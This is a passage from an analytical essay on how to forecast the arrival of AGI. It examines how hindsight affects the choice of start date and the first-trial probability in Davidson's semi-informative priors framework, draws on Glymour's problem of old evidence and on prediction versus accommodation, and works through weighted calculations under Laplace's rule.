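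Hindsight may also affect the first-trial probability. Davidson says that the initial weight on a version of the model should not reflect the failure to build AGI so far. But he avoids first-trial probabilities much above 1/100 partly because, after decades of failure, they would make him think AGI was probably impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, an initial 20% weight on impossibility would have risen to 67% by 2020. He can defend this as a check on whether an assumption has absurd consequences, but it still uses the record of failure to help choose the probability, and the formula then applies the same record again.

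Since the start date and the first-trial probability are partly interchangeable, a forecaster could also keep 1956 and bring in hindsight by changing the first-trial probability. If she raises it from 1/300 to 1/50 because of deep learning, the odds rise by a factor of 3.1. Moving the date to 2020 would raise them by less, whichever of the two probabilities she used.

Choosing 1956 as the start date also involves some hindsight, but that doesn't justify the much larger amount involved in choosing 2020. The survival of AI research is only weak evidence that AGI is near, because a field can last for centuries without reaching its main goal, as alchemy did. GPT-3's ability to attempt many tasks with one model is much more direct evidence.

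### Old evidence and accommodation

Philosophers of science have a related difficulty with evidence that everyone already has. Clark Glymour described it in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). If a person is certain of some evidence E, its probability for her is 1, with or without any hypothesis H. Bayes' rule then gives

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H),

so the evidence can't support anything. Yet old evidence plainly does support new theories. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and physicists rightly counted it in favour of general relativity when Einstein explained the shift in 1915.

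A forecaster in 2026 has this problem with AlexNet. She already knows about it, so she has to ask how much it would have changed her mind if she hadn't. Davidson uses his person in isolation to answer that question. Glymour doubted that such questions have definite answers, and the choice of start date shows why. Without AlexNet, nobody would have thought to propose 2012, so there may be no fact about how much weight a forecaster who had never heard of the contest would have given that year.

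A second debate concerns whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting data than for accommodating data its author had already seen. In *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers from all of it. Annie might have overfitted by making her theory so flexible that it fits accidents in the data, while Penny's correct predictions are a sign that Penny did not.

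Hitchcock and Sober allow that fitting a theory to known data can be better than predicting new data. Annie fits her theory to all the data, while Penny uses only some of it and predicts the rest. Penny's success reassures us that she didn't overfit. If we know that Annie balanced fit against simplicity, we don't need that reassurance, and Annie has the advantage of more data. The Akaike criterion, one standard way to strike that balance, penalizes a model for each adjustable number. An extra number improves the model's score only if it makes the data at least roughly 2.7 times as likely.

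Someone who picks a start date in hindsight is like Annie, who fits her theory to data she already has. Checking whether the date overfits the data is a fairer test than asking when she thought of it. The break in training compute around 2010 was also chosen to fit known data, but it passes this test easily because the doubling times before and after it are so far apart. A break in 2017 would add an adjustable date to the compute trend, which shows no lasting acceleration at that point.

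That argument covers only the claim that inputs changed. Nobody has data on how the yearly chance of AGI changed, because no year since 1956 has produced AGI.

### Fixing the date by inputs alone

One remedy is to choose the date from what the isolated forecaster's bulletins would show, without looking at results. This removes the first step of the objection. If she moves the start date to 2010 because training compute began to grow faster, she can later hear about AlexNet and GPT-3 and adjust her forecast for them.

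The forecaster still has to decide which input to track. Davidson collected several measures of growth in the number of AI researchers, and they give conflicting results. Attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018, which suggests a surge. But OECD figures show that AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019 and by only 3% a year in the last ten of those years, which suggests a slowdown. If she can choose between these measures after the fact, she keeps most of the freedom that the remedy was supposed to remove.

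Inputs also provide evidence about results. Davidson lists as a drawback of his researcher-based models that they don't account for the rapid growth in AI researchers being evidence of impressive progress. An attentive forecaster in isolation could guess from her bulletins that something was working. If she moves the start date because budgets rose, some of what she later hears about AlexNet will not be new to her.

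A rule based on spending would probably have restarted the count in the early 1980s, during the expert-systems boom. Training compute kept growing at about its old pace until around 2010, so a rule based on compute would not have restarted it then. This favours the compute rule, although anyone making the comparison today already knows which boom lasted.

### Stating a rule before looking

A forecaster can limit her freedom further by first writing down a rule for choosing the start date, then accepting whatever date it gives. Medical researchers do something similar when they register which outcome they will measure before collecting data. This works well to stop people from choosing whatever gives the result they want, but it comes too late for dates already in the past, because a forecaster writing a rule in 2026 already knows which years she hopes it will pick.

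The next best option is to borrow a rule that somebody wrote for another purpose, such as Davidson's threshold of 10^21 operations, which puts the start in 2016. He wrote it after all three events and knew how far GPT-3 had exceeded it. But he derived the number from the brain, and 2016 isn't one of the three candidate years, which is some reassurance that he didn't tune the threshold to match them.

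Davidson would like to collect technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, and see how well his method would have forecast them. Rules for choosing a start date could be tested on other fields in the same way. The strongest argument for 2012 is the rule that the count restarts when a field abandons its old methods for a much better one. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported far better results from the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device, than other designs had achieved, and laboratories elsewhere soon switched to it. The rule would have restarted the count for fusion power in 1968. Fifty years later nobody had built a fusion power plant. Laplace's rule, starting from 1968, gives that outcome a probability of 1 in 51, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives it 86%.

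One case proves little, and a proper test would need a list of cases compiled by someone who didn't know how they turned out. But the example does suggest that a real change of method doesn't rule out a very long wait.

### Keeping 1956 and adding the progress as evidence

A third option is to leave the start date unchanged and treat deep learning explicitly as evidence. The forecaster starts with a 3.7% probability of AGI by 2040, at 1/300. She then estimates how many times more likely the progress since 2012 would be if AGI were going to arrive by 2040 than if it were not, and multiplies the odds by that number once.

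Stating the factor explicitly makes disagreements easier to locate. A forecaster who believes in even odds of AGI by 2040 needs a factor of about 26 if she starts from 1/300, or 8.5 if she starts from 1/50. She can then defend that factor directly, whereas a start date of 2020 leaves the factor it implies unstated.

The factor is hard to estimate. Even if AGI were a century away, people might well have built programs that label photographs, translate and write essays, since researchers have often succeeded at narrow tasks without getting close to general intelligence. The more likely it seems that they would have, the smaller the factor. Hindsight bias affects this estimate too, because the progress now looks like the natural path to AGI.

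Treating connected events as independent is another mistake. If AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3 each multiply the odds by four, the total factor is 64, and a forecast of 3.7% becomes 71%. But AlexNet's success made further success with neural networks less surprising, so the later factors should be smaller. Using the full factors counts some of the same evidence twice. With invented values of 4, 1.5 and 2, the total factor is 12 and the forecast is 31%.

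Applying a single factor also doesn't account for the idea behind a late start date, which is that earlier failures are weak evidence about the present. The factor raises the forecast, but all seventy failures still count. A forecaster who takes this idea seriously but isn't sure of it needs to consider several start dates together.

### Spreading weight over several dates

Davidson handles uncertainty about the model by giving each version an initial weight and revising the weights as evidence comes in. He at first thought the revision was optional, but an example about a red button changed his mind. In the example, Alex gives 50% to the theory that each press has an even chance of making a sound, and 50% to the theory that the button never makes one. If Alex keeps those weights fixed, he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance that at least one of the first three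 presses does is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Yet he gives only 50% to the button being able to make a sound at all. To avoid the contradiction, he has to trust the second theory more after each silent press.

Open Philanthropy's copy shows how to revise the weights. If two versions start with equal weights, and one gave the record so far a probability of 50% while the other gave it 25%, their weights become 67% and 33%.

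The same method works for start dates. Laplace's rule gives n consecutive years without AGI a probability of 1/(n + 1), so the probability of no AGI by the end of 2026 is 1/71 with a 1956 start, 1/15 with 2012, 1/10 with 2017 and 1/7 with 2020. If the four dates begin with equal weights, dividing each probability by their total gives new weights of about 4%, 21%, 31% and 44%. Averaging the four forecasts with these weights gives a 29% chance of AGI by 2030 and 58% by 2040, compared with 23% and 47% if the weights stay equal.

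It seems odd that seventy years without AGI should make a forecaster more optimistic. The 2020 start gains weight only because six years without AGI count against it instead of seventy. Davidson found a similar effect when he gave equal initial weight to a rule based on calendar years and one based on researchers. After updating on the absence of AGI up to 2020, the researcher rule's weight fell to 38% with a 1956 start but only to 48% with a 2000 start.

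To compare the dates over the same seventy years, the calculation also implicitly assumes that the 2020 start gave AGI zero probability of arriving before 2020. That strong assumption is easy to make afterwards. Davidson's definition requires only that earlier failures reveal little about later chances.

The years before a late start could instead be treated as an earlier regime with its own unknown chance of success, also under Laplace's rule. With a 2020 start, the 64 failures up to 2020 then have a probability of 1/65 and the six since then 1/7, for a combined 1/455. This is much lower than the 1/71 from a single regime beginning in 1956, so the weights reverse in favor of the single regime.

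| Treatment of the four dates, under Laplace's rule | Weights on 1956, 2012, 2017 and 2020 | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, never revised | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 23% | 47% |
| Revised, with AGI impossible before each start | 4%, 21%, 31%, 44% | 29% | 58% |
| Revised, with an earlier regime before each late start | 74%, 6%, 8%, 12% | 12% | 28% |

None of these rows uses the progress itself as evidence. The forecaster can include it once, by estimating how much more likely it would be if the regime had changed recently. If it is four times as likely under each of the three late dates as under 1956, the weight on 1956 in the last row falls from 74% to 41%, and the forecasts rise to 20% and 42%. Raising them again because GPT-3 was impressive would count the same evidence twice.

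The list still reflects hindsight, because she added 2012, 2017 and 2020 after seeing what happened in those years. A person in 1956 who expected a new regime at some point would have had to consider every year, including years that are still in the future now. Suppose she gave equal weight to each start year from 1956 to 2055 and treated AGI as impossible before the start. By the end of 2026, the absence of AGI would have raised the weight on the regime not having begun yet from 29% to 86%. Her forecast would be 12% by 2030 and 41% by 2040, well below the 29% and 58% from the list of four start years. Even these lower figures are high mainly because they use Laplace's rule.

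With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this makes little difference. If AGI was impossible before each start date, the revised weights on the four dates are 22%, 26%, 26% and 26%. If an earlier regime came first, each weight stays within 0.1 percentage points of 25%. The forecast for 2040 is 4.2% in both cases, the same as with unrevised weights.
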